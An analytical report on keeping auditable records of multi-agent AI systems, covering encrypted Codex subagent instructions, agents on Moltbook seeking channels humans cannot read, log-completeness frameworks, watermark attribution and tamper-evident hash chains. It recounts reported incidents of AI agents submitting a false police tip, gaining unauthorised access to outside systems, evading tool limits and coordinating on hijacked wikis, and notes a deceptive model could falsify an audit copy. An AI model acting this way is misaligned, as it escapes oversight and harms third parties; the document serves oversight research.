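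If a breach does happen, the insurer with tighter access limits loses all 1.83 million messages, while the one with the short retention period loses 300,000. An insurer also knows its retention period exactly but can only guess at the chance of a breach. Lilli ran for more than two years, and according to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners found nothing wrong. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on access limits alone. It is a weaker reason to delete everything early, because the insurer could also split the archive or its keys so that no single break-in exposes all the messages.

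### The Moltbook posts asking for private channels

Around the time of the breach, agents posted on Moltbook asking for channels that humans could not read. One post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), recommends ClaudeConnect, a messaging tool with encryption so that nobody, "not the server, not even the humans", can read the messages unless the agents choose to share them. Its reasons are mostly practical, such as sharing context with an agent on another machine and backing up memory.

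Much of this may not have come from the agents. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Eudaemon_0, an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging, favoured an app its human user had made. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, cites a researcher who investigated the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn adds that models learn from science fiction and from forums where people often ask to continue in private, so a model is likely to write requests for a private channel on such a site.

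In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Agents that run on OpenClaw wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent without human prompting should post fairly evenly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length, and took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.0.

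Li could not determine where the claims about secret languages came from. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents, these claims fell from 0.75% to 0.48% of content, a much smaller drop than for posts hostile to humans. Timing is also limited evidence of who chose the words because, as Li acknowledges, an owner can have an agent post promotional material on a perfectly regular schedule.

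*Controversy surrounding Moltbook* argues that the marketing matters little because a tool for private messages between agents now exists, whoever promoted it. This is a fair point about risk, since an agent could use the tool to hide something from its operator, but it does not show that agents ought to have such a channel.

The arguments for short retention all concern the interests of people or organisations, namely claimants, employees and the owners of leaked passwords. Encryption would have protected the Moltbook users whose API keys Wiz could read, which is a good reason to use it. But if only the agents could open a channel, they would decide what the claimant, the insurer or an investigator may see, and protecting the claimant's privacy does not require that. Any claim that agents have their own interests in private communication would need separate support, and posts that may be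 advertisements for a messaging app are poor evidence for it.

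## Messages the operator stores but cannot read

In June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting the instructions that one agent sends another in its coding tool, Codex. The computer of the developer who runs the agents stores these instructions, but the developer cannot read them because only OpenAI can decrypt them.

### How a main agent assigns work

Codex is an open-source harness that runs on the developer's computer, while its models run on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, the main agent can create subagents, each with its own context. One might revise an interface while another writes tests, and the main agent then combines their results.

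The main agent gives instructions through three actions. `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and sets its first task. `send_message` leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn. `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn. OpenAI offers the same actions to developers who build applications on its Responses interface. Subagents there can create further subagents, and their names record the ancestry. For example, `/root/reviewer/tester` means that the main agent, `/root`, created a reviewer, which created a tester.

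### What the local history lost

Until June, Codex saved these instructions as plain text in the local session history. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) reproduces one: "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Newer entries contain encrypted text instead. Each record has one field for readable content and another for encrypted content, and Codex now leaves the readable field empty.

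The main agent's model writes the instruction on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it and send the ciphertext to Codex. Codex saves the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. The servers then decrypt it and pass the plain text to the subagent's model. The readable instruction never reaches the developer's computer, so no local program can capture it.

The developer can still see when the main agent created a subagent, which commands the subagent ran, which files it changed and what result it returned. But if a subagent deletes the wrong file, the developer cannot tell from the session history whether the main agent ordered the deletion or the subagent misunderstood a sensible instruction.

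OpenAI already hid some text from Codex users. Codex receives the model's reasoning as ciphertext, which OpenAI documented in May 2025. The compressed summaries that replace the older parts of long sessions are also encrypted. *Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes reasoning from instructions. Reasoning records how a model reached its own answer, whereas an instruction makes another agent act, and that agent may be able to run commands on the developer's machine.

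### Who can decrypt the instructions

In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. Codex works differently, because OpenAI runs both models and holds the key. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* that OpenAI can read the instructions, but a developer who examines the local files cannot.

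Suppose the insurer's agents worked this way and the medical-review agent refused the physiotherapy. The insurer could produce the refusal and the agent's tool calls, but not a readable copy of the intake agent's instruction, which may have named the wrong operation. Keeping the records longer would not help, since the insurer could not have read the instruction even on the day the intake agent sent it. OpenAI could read it for as long as it had the key and a copy of the ciphertext, but the insurer would have to answer for the refusal.

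However, OpenAI may not keep the ciphertext. If a customer has switched off storage at OpenAI, the only lasting copy may be on the customer's disk, while the key is at OpenAI. An investigator would then need both the customer and OpenAI to cooperate. If OpenAI destroyed the key, the customer's file would become permanently unreadable, even if the customer's retention rules or a legal hold (a duty to stop deleting records because of a dispute or an investigation) required the customer to preserve it.

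Enterprise and Edu customers may have another way to read the instructions, because OpenAI gives them Codex activity logs through its Compliance Platform. But Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether the platform keeps readable copies of the encrypted instructions. OpenAI relies on such logs itself when its security software flags unusual Codex activity. An AI agent reads the logs, including the original request and the tool results, to work out what the user and Codex intended.

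### Which models the change affected

The encryption is part of MultiAgentV2, the newer of two protocols Codex can use for subagents. Whether a developer can avoid it depends on the model. The dates below come from Vaughan's posts, including *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), and from The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
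|---|---|
| 5 June | OpenAI merges the encryption into Codex's public code |
| 8 June | OpenAI releases it in version 0.138.0 |
| 4 July | A user reports that GPT-5.5 uses the new protocol even when the user has switched it off |
| 14 July | Version 0.144.4 makes the new protocol the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and users cannot switch it off in the ordinary settings |
| 15 July | The Decoder reports that OpenAI has apparently returned GPT-5.5 to readable instructions |

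GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, still used the older protocol, which left instructions readable. A developer could therefore keep a full local record by choosing a weaker model.

Accounts differ on GPT-5.5. Vaughan's post of 17 July and *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026), dated 24 July, still list it among the models with compulsory encryption. Both rely on the user report of 4 July, so they are not evidence that the problem lasted beyond The Decoder's article. Encryption was most likely compulsory for GPT-5.5 in early July and no longer compulsory by mid-July, although The Decoder was not certain of this.

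The new protocol also caused failures. The Decoder cites several developers whose subagents could not start work because their instructions would not decrypt, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

### Why OpenAI may have encrypted the instructions

OpenAI had confirmed the change by mid-July but had not explained it, according to The Decoder. Many users suspect that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Instructions between agents show how a strong model breaks up a task, which makes them valuable training data. The Decoder adds that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

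The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible and simpler reason for the encryption. OpenAI's API already gives customers encrypted intermediate data to send back with their next request, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store the plain text between requests. Encrypted instructions would fit this stateless design.

Privacy alone does not explain why the developer cannot read the text. Before June, Codex carried instructions between requests as plain text, and OpenAI did not have to store them then either. OpenAI needs encryption only if it wants to stop the customer from reading or altering the text, and a digital signature would reveal alterations while leaving the text readable. Preventing distillation is a better explanation. It would also explain why Luna, the model least worth copying, kept readable instructions. This is still a guess, and the protection would be incomplete, because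 a rival could train on the subagents' readable results.

### The proposal for a readable copy

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported the loss of the audit trail on 13 June as issue 28058 in Codex's public code repository and traced it to the change of 5 June. According to Vaughan, Remizov proposed that Codex keep the encrypted instruction for delivery and save a readable copy in the local history and traces. Codex would reject an instruction whose copy was empty, and a limit of 8 KiB per message, about four times the size of the insurer's typical message, would keep the files small.

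Remizov also wrote a working version in a separate copy of the Codex code. It has three modes:

| Mode | What the subagent's model receives from Codex | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Ciphertext, which OpenAI decrypts | Nothing of the instruction |
| Encrypted with audit | Ciphertext, which OpenAI decrypts | A plain-text copy |
| Plain text | Plain text | The instruction itself |

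An OpenAI contributor declined the change, saying the protocol was still under development. According to Vaughan (2026), the issue was still open on 27 July and OpenAI had not officially responded.

As Vaughan describes the design, the main agent supplies both the encrypted instruction and the readable copy. Codex cannot decrypt the instruction to check it against the copy, so it can reject an empty copy but cannot detect a false one. A careless model might write a vague summary in the copy, and a deceptive one could write something harmless while ordering something else. OpenAI could fix this weakness by having its servers make the copy from the exact text they encrypt, but the developer would still have to trust those servers.

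Vaughan also suggests that the arrangement would preserve whatever intellectual property protection OpenAI wants. That is hard to accept if OpenAI wants to stop rivals from training on the instructions, because every customer would have a readable copy on disk. OpenAI could reduce the risk of copying, though not eliminate it, by offering the readable copy only to approved customers, as it already does with zero data retention.

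Until OpenAI changes the protocol, developers can avoid Codex's built-in subagents. Vaughan describes saving one Codex session's answer to a file and giving that file to a second session as its prompt. The instruction is then on the developer's disk before any agent acts on it, but the developer has to build the coordination that Codex would otherwise provide. A simpler option is to tell the main agent to save a summary of each task to a file before it creates a subagent. This works only if the model complies, and the summary may differ from the instruction. Vaughan also recommends that developers read the instructions in the prompts that ask them to approve a new subagent. This probably fails for encrypted instructions, because they reach Codex as ciphertext.

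### What the readable copy would expose

Encrypting instructions gives some protection against theft, because someone who copies the developer's session files cannot read any password or diagnosis in the instructions. Keeping a plain-text copy would remove that protection.

That benefit is limited because Codex leaves the user's request, the commands and the results readable, and an instruction usually draws on the same material. Suppose a quarter of the insurer's 10,000 daily messages are instructions and the insurer keeps everything for 30 days. A thief would find 225,000 readable messages without the copies and 300,000 with them. The count rises by a third, but the amount of information probably rises by less, since the medical-review agent's answer is likely to repeat the surgery date from its instruction.

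Where the copy goes matters more, because Remizov's proposal would also write it to traces, which may go to an outside tracing service. The insurer could reduce the exposure by leaving the copy out of those traces and encrypting it on disk with its own key. The insurer could then read the instructions during an investigation and destroy the key when the retention period ends.

Hidden instructions also create a privacy risk, because the operator cannot check what it's main agent wrote for the kind of needless sharing that *AgentLeak* measured. For an operator that handles personal data, keeping a short-lived copy encrypted with its own key seems worth the added exposure. Vaughan adds that some operators may need such a copy to meet the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems. A hobbyist who can rerun a failed task has less reason to keep one.

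### August to December 2026

OpenAI kept the encryption in its Responses interface and extended it to newer models. As of 22 November, its multi-agent guide covers GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI still describes the messages between agents as encrypted and gives no reason. The GPT-5.6 models include Luna, so choosing Luna does not make the messages readable in this interface, although it did in Codex.

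In the guide's sample output, both the main agent's instruction and the subagent's reply are encrypted. The application can still read the sender, the recipient, the task name, and an identifier that links each action to its outcome. OpenAI advises developers to keep the records of these actions if they need them for tracing, but such a trace would show who wrote to whom without revealing the content of the messages. OpenAI also does not support summaries of the models' reasoning when the multi-agent feature is on, so developers cannot use them to guess the content of an encrypted instruction.

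The creating agent also decides how much of its own history a new subagent receives, and in the sample it passes on everything. A developer could work out much of what the subagent knew from the readable parts of the main agent's history, but not the subagent's task.

A newer product may reveal more. On 10 September, OpenAI launched a service in which it runs the Codex harness for customers (*Introducing the Agents API*, OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI, a message between agents in this service contains its text "when available", but the records of actions such as creating a subagent can omit the text. The live stream of events is not a full transcript, but customers can look up each subagent's saved history afterwards. OpenAI's guide does not specify when the text is available or whether the saved history includes the original instruction. To find out, an operator can run a small job with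 several agents and then try to reconstruct from the saved records what each one was told to do, a test that Vaughan recommended for Codex in July.

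## What an investigator needs from the record

An operator trying to reconstruct a job from its saved records needs a standard for when the records are good enough. *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April 2026, derives one from the verdict an investigator has to deliver.

### The parts of a verdict

The paper writes a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under investigation, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection against later changes to the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record:

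| Part | Condition | Question at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What did the medical-review agent do, and with what input? |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | Was the refusal its first decision, or a retry after someone had blocked another? |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did the refusal comply with the insurer's rules? |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who set the task, and who carried it out? |
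| σ | Evidence integrity | Could anyone have changed the record since? |

The paper measures a log's coverage separately from its fidelity because a log can have one without the other. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary details recorded for each logged action. For example, a log that lists every database query but omits the search terms and results covers all the queries, but nobody can reconstruct any of them.

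Integrity supports the other four conditions, since a complete record is of little use if the insurer could have rewritten it. The paper's scale for integrity runs from no protection to digital signatures. Signing an old log protects it only from the time of signing.

*Auditable Agents* treats privacy as a limit on how operators collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth condition. It acknowledges that it has no worked-out way to reconcile detailed records with the duty to collect as little personal data as possible. The insurer can therefore use the framework to see what it loses by deleting a message, but not to decide whether the loss is worth accepting.

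### How one missing field blocks a verdict

Checking a rule against a record can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. The paper's main proposition is that a rule is undecidable if even one field it needs, such as a time or the name of an approver, is missing from every relevant entry. The proof follows in a few lines from the premise that a decision requires every necessary field to appear somewhere in the record.

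The paper says that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field necessary, but it is useful in practice. If the insurer's log format has no field for human approval, the insurer cannot check any rule about approvals, however many messages it logs.

A missing field prevents an investigator from checking a rule only if every copy is lost, so a copy in the receiving agent's transcript can still show whether the rule was followed. The fields an investigator needs can also depend on the case. Suppose an insurer's refusal requires both a medical review and a correct surgery date. If no review took place, the insurer broke the rule whatever date the agents used, so the investigator doesn't need the date.

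The proposition covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The framework excludes rules that require judgement, such as a rule against sharing more than a task needs.

### The insurer without the text of one assignment

Suppose the intake agent sent a message assigning the physiotherapy review, and every copy of the message's text is gone, but the harness kept the sender, recipient, time and claim number. The claim form, the hospital's letter, the medical-review agent's tool calls and the refusal also survive.

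| Question | Can the insurer still answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the intake agent assign a review? | Yes, from the sender, recipient and claim number |
| Did the assignment come before the refusal? | Yes, from the times |
| What did the medical-review agent look up? | Yes, from its tool calls |
| Which surgery date did the intake agent pass on? | Only if the date reappears in a later record |
| Did the intake agent suggest refusing the claim? | No |
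| Did it mention the claimant's sister needlessly? | No |

Comparing the dates in the hospital's letter and the refusal may not be enough to trace an error either. If the letter gives 3 March and the refusal gives 3 May, the investigator knows that the date changed in between, but not which agent changed it.

The paper's measures would barely reflect the loss, even though it leaves the insurer with no answer for the claimant. If the claim took forty messages and each needs five fields (the four that survive and the text), coverage is still 100%. Fidelity is 80% for the damaged message and 100% for the other 39, an average of 99.5%. Responsibility attribution can also score 100%, because the paper counts a case as complete when the record names everyone in the chain from the agent that acted back to the person who started the work.

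*Auditable Agents* leaves the minimum scores to each operator and gives no guidance on how high they should be. The insurer would do better to list the disputes it expects, such as wrong dates and missing approvals, and check that the fields needed to settle each one are kept long enough.

It can also save an answer before deleting the text. When the intake agent sends an assignment, the harness could compare its surgery date with the one in the hospital's letter and keep only "match" or "no match". *Auditable Agents* describes a similar tool, Aegis, which checks each tool call against the operator's rules before it runs and stores the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Speed is therefore no great obstacle to keeping such records, although Aegis also stores the full contents of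 each call, which the insurer would have to leave out. A saved answer doesn't help with questions nobody foresaw, such as whether an agent suggested refusing the claim.

An investigator who finds no second assignment in the log cannot tell whether the intake agent never sent one or the harness failed to record it. The paper leaves this problem open but suggests explicitly marking the start and end of each phase of the work. The insurer could also number the messages and keep the numbers after it deletes the text, so that an investigator could at least see that a message had been deleted.

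### Experiments on recovering lost information

The best available test of whether investigators can infer a deleted message from what remains is *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *Auditable Agents* uses its results as evidence on missing logs. The experiments remove the agents' names and the boundaries between their contributions but keep the text, and the task is to work out which agent wrote each passage.

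The method must be set up before the agents write. A language model gives every possible next token a score and picks one partly at random. Nian and colleagues shift these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding text. Readers do not notice the shift, but an auditor who has the keys can measure how well each token fits each agent's pattern. The auditor averages these measurements over 64 tokens at a time. The average stays positive for the agent that wrote the passage and near zero for the others. The auditor marks a boundary where a different agent's average becomes the highest.

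The first experiment used groups of four, five or six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 conversations in each of nine settings. All agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order in which the agents followed one another in the text, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. That order may not match who sent messages to whom.

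Much of the difference in accuracy came from the planted signal. Two language models that saw only the text, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, got at most a third of the tokens right, not far above guessing. A statistical method that compared passages with a profile of each agent reached 73–77% without a planted signal, and two older signalling methods reached 74–84%.

Nian and colleagues then replaced names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders. Accuracy barely changed, except for a small drop in two of the settings with six agents. The auditor could still tell who had written a sentence about a patient but did not recover the patient's name.

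Rewriting the text weakened the signal. In a test that gave the auditor the true boundaries, translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with text that carried no signal. Agents that summarise each other's messages rewrite them all the time, probably more heavily than a translation does.

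The second experiment is closer to an investigation. It used a benchmark of 184 failed jobs in which people had already marked the agent at fault and the decisive error. Most of the work used the 126 jobs that came from automatically generated agent teams. Nian and colleagues either gave every agent the same name or joined the text together and cut it again at random points. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the agent at fault by reading the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named the right agent.

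| Condition | Whole transcript | Step by step | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and boundaries intact | 54.3 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
| Names removed, no signal | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Names removed, signal used | 24.5 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Boundaries scrambled, no signal | 24.5 | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| Boundaries scrambled, signal used | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.3 |

The scores near zero are expected, because when every agent in a transcript is called "Agent", the model has no name to choose. With the signal, the model regained roughly half of its original accuracy but was still wrong more than three times out of four. It was even worse at finding the decisive step, succeeding in 12.5–25.5% of cases with the names intact and in 4.5–14.7% after recovery. A stronger model would probably do better in every row, but even one that read the transcript perfectly would depend on the recovered names being right.

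None of this would help the insurer much with the July complaint, where only the names survive. The method could confirm that the medical-review agent wrote the refusal, which the insurer already knows. *Auditable Agents* states that no later analysis can recover a detail that left no trace in the surviving material. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so an insurer that rents a closed model would need the provider's help. It also assumes that the agents cooperate, since Nian and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge the signal.

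Investigators have recovered deleted agent messages from surviving copies. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over DSEwiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers, and left about 17,000 posts there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They did not have to infer the wording, because the wiki had kept the old versions.

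### Detection delay and the retention period

Even a perfect record is useless if the operator deletes it before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the delay between an incident and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 45 days. This is an assumption for illustration, not a measured value. It means that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light each day, about 1 in 45, however old it is. The share of incidents that someone discovers while the messages still exist is then:

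share covered = 1 − e^(−retention period / mean delay)

With 30 days of retention, the exponent is −30/45, and the share is about 49%. With 183 days, it is about 98%.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its mean. Suppose instead that a live monitor catches half of all incidents at once, and that the rest take 90 days on average, again with an exponential distribution. The overall mean is still 45 days, but the results differ:

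| Retention period | Exponential delays | Half caught at once, half slow |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14% | 54% |
| 30 days | 49% | 64% |
| 90 days | 86% | 82% |
| 183 days | 98% | 93% |
| 365 days | over 99.9% | 99% |

Short retention looks better in the second case, but mostly because of incidents that the monitor has already caught. In the slow half of incidents, an investigator has only the stored messages to work from, and 30-day retention covers only 28% of those incidents.

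The formula also overstates how often the insurer would still have the messages, because deletion continues after discovery until staff suspend it. If they take five days to do so, a 30-day retention period works only for delays of up to 25 days, and the share of cases covered falls from 49% to 43%. Many investigations also need messages from well before the incident. If the intake agent sent its assignment 20 days before the refusal, the assignment survives only if the claimant complains within ten days of the refusal. Under the original assumption, that happens in 20% of cases.

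*Auditable Agents* defines detection delay as the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to prove it. With good logging, that delay may be less than a second, but the retention period has to last until someone looks at the record.

### Delays at Anthropic

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip through it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

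Anthropic still had its logs, so deletion did not hinder this investigation. If it had kept them for only 30 days, they would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked. The 72-day delay is not extreme, since under the exponential assumption about one incident in five takes at least that long to come to light.

The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

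A more serious incident took longer to find. During security tests, a set-up mistake connected Claude models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

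At least 182 days therefore passed between the fourth incident and its discovery. Under the exponential assumption, fewer than 2% of incidents should take that long to discover. One case cannot refute the assumption, but it suggests that an operator should not rely on the 98% figure for 183 days. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but had not searched them, so deletion did not contribute to the delay.

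Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Both findings depend on Anthropic having kept the transcripts. If it had deleted half of them, it could have said only that the remaining half contained no others as severe.

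### OpenAI's agents and their message boards

On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Five days later, Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported that researchers had found more such sites. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track and disclose such behaviour, along with six reports on cases it had observed in the previous six months. An outsider checking the oldest of these cases that month could have needed records about six months old.

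Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. For the wiki's owner or a regulator, those weeks count as part of the delay. A company that suspends deletion as soon as its own staff notice a problem preserves the evidence for outsiders too, even if it discloses the problem late.

In July, OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while coordinating through a message board of their own. METR (2026) investigated the attack using more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. One person would need nearly 1,200 hours to read the messages and files alone, at a minute each. METR used AI agents for much of the analysis, though it describes them as often unreliable. It also notes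 that its data did not capture a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity.

On 1 September, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. A deletion timer could be the reason, but so could crashes or faulty recording. Small losses add up when an investigator has to follow a chain of messages. If each message had an independent 10% chance of being missing, a chain of five would be complete only 59% of the time. Real losses tend to cluster, which would leave more chains complete but others missing entirely.

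Faster detection can make up for shorter retention. In the exponential formula, coverage depends only on the ratio of retention to mean detection delay, so cutting the delay from 45 days to 15 raises coverage as much as extending retention from 30 days to 90. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals in the Hugging Face case "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably would not have blocked the false police tip, because Anthropic had deliberately sent that model to real websites.

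## Logs that reveal tampering

A message that survives until the July complaint is weak evidence if the insurer could have edited it in June. Anyone with write access to an ordinary log file can change a date in it and leave no trace. A tamper-evident log is designed to let others detect later changes, but it does not prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), point out that cryptography cannot stop an attacker from deleting entries, and that preventing deletion would take write-once hardware such as a recordable disc or a paper printout.

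### A hash chain with four records

In a hash chain, the harness hashes each new record together with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, for example all zeros. The harness stores h(i) next to record i, so each hash depends on every record up to that point.

Suppose the intake agent passed on the wrong surgery date, 3 May instead of 3 March, and the medical-review agent refused the physiotherapy because of it. After the complaint, an employee changes record 2 so that the medical-review agent seems to have misread a correct date. The hashes in the table are invented and have only four characters instead of the 64 in a real hash.

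| i | Record | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent opens the claim | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Intake agent gives the surgery date as 3 May (changed to 3 March) | a94b | 5e07 |
| 3 | Medical-review agent refuses the physiotherapy | 30f8 | c81d |
| 4 | Intake agent sends the refusal to the claimant | d265 | 92b6 |

If the employee changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes h(2) gets 5e07 but finds a94b in the log. The employee can replace a94b with 5e07, but then h(3) no longer matches, because it depends on h(2). Once the employee replaces all three hashes, the chain is consistent again and the log alone contains no sign of the change.

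*Agent Flight Recorder* measured about 48 microseconds to format and hash an event. At that speed, the employee could recompute the hashes for 30 days of the insurer's messages in under 15 seconds. A hash chain alone therefore reveals accidents and careless edits, but not tampering by someone who controls the whole log.

### Signatures, erased keys and published hashes

The harness can sign each hash. An employee who can edit the log but does not have the private key cannot produce valid signatures for the three new hashes, though someone with the key can. An insurer that signs with its own key can therefore still rewrite its log, even though it reaches the top of the integrity scale in *Auditable Agents*. Once an outsider has a signed hash, however, the insurer cannot easily deny having issued it.

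Another approach is to change the key as the log grows and erase the old ones. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, a paper whose first version dates from 1998, developed this idea for logs that must survive a break-in, and Schneier and Kelsey combined it with a hash chain. Their scheme replaces signatures with authentication codes, which one secret key both creates and checks. It works much like the chain of encryption keys that provides forward secrecy:

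1. The logging machine creates a secret key, A(0), and shares it with a trusted machine, such as an auditor's.
2. For record j, the logging machine uses A(j) to compute an authentication code for the current hash.
3. It hashes A(j) to get A(j+1), then erases A(j).

An intruder who arrives after record 1,000 finds only the key for record 1,001. The intruder cannot work out the earlier keys from it, so they cannot make a valid code for an altered record 2. The auditor can derive every key from A(0) and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey also derive each record's encryption key from A(j), so the intruder cannot read the older records.

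The auditor has to check all the codes. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe an intruder who changes old text, recomputes the hash chain and uses the current key to make a valid code for the newest hash. The codes on the altered records no longer match, but an auditor who checks only the newest code will accept the log.

Erasing keys protects an honest operator's log from a later intruder, but an operator that planned to cheat from the start could keep a copy of A(0). In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) therefore assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the first record. A claimant's lawyer would probably view the insurer the same way.

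If the operator might be dishonest, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the insurer sends its latest hash to the hospital every evening, and the hospital saved d265 in March. The log that the insurer produces in July ends in 92b6, so the hospital knows that something before that point has changed. The hospital learns nothing about other patients' claims from the hash. Schneier and Kelsey propose that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that nobody can rewrite one log undetected without rewriting both.

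The insurer can still alter any record it wrote after the last exchange. That is up to 10,000 messages if exchanges happen daily, or about 417 if they happen hourly.

### Proving that one record is present

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that a log contains a particular record. To show the hospital that record 2 belongs to the log ending in d265, the insurer also has to supply records 3 and 4. In a real log, the later records would include other people's claims.

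A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs. With the same four records, the harness first hashes each one, which gives L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then combines neighbours:

- A = H(L1, L2)
- B = H(L3, L4)
- root = H(A, B)

The root depends on all four records. To prove that record 2 is present, the insurer gives the hospital an inclusion proof, which consists of L1 and B, along with the record itself. The hospital hashes the record to get L2, combines L1 and L2 to get A, combines A and B, and compares the result with the root it already has. It never sees records 1, 3 or 4. However, it could guess a very predictable neighbouring record from its hash unless the insurer adds a random number to each record before hashing it.

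The proof that a record is present needs one hash per level of the tree. A million records need 20 levels, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The insurer would reach a million messages after 100 days. Each doubling of the log adds one hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives this growth as O(lg N) for a log of N records.

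Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million log entries, which the insurer would take about 22 years to write. Their program needed 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen entry was in the log, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. It added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core of 2009 hardware, fast enough to handle the insurer's daily traffic in about six seconds.

### Consistency proofs and missing endings

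An inclusion proof ties a record to one root, but the log gets a new root whenever it grows. A dishonest insurer could give the hospital one root in March and build July's root from a different history. A consistency proof shows that the later log contains all of the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

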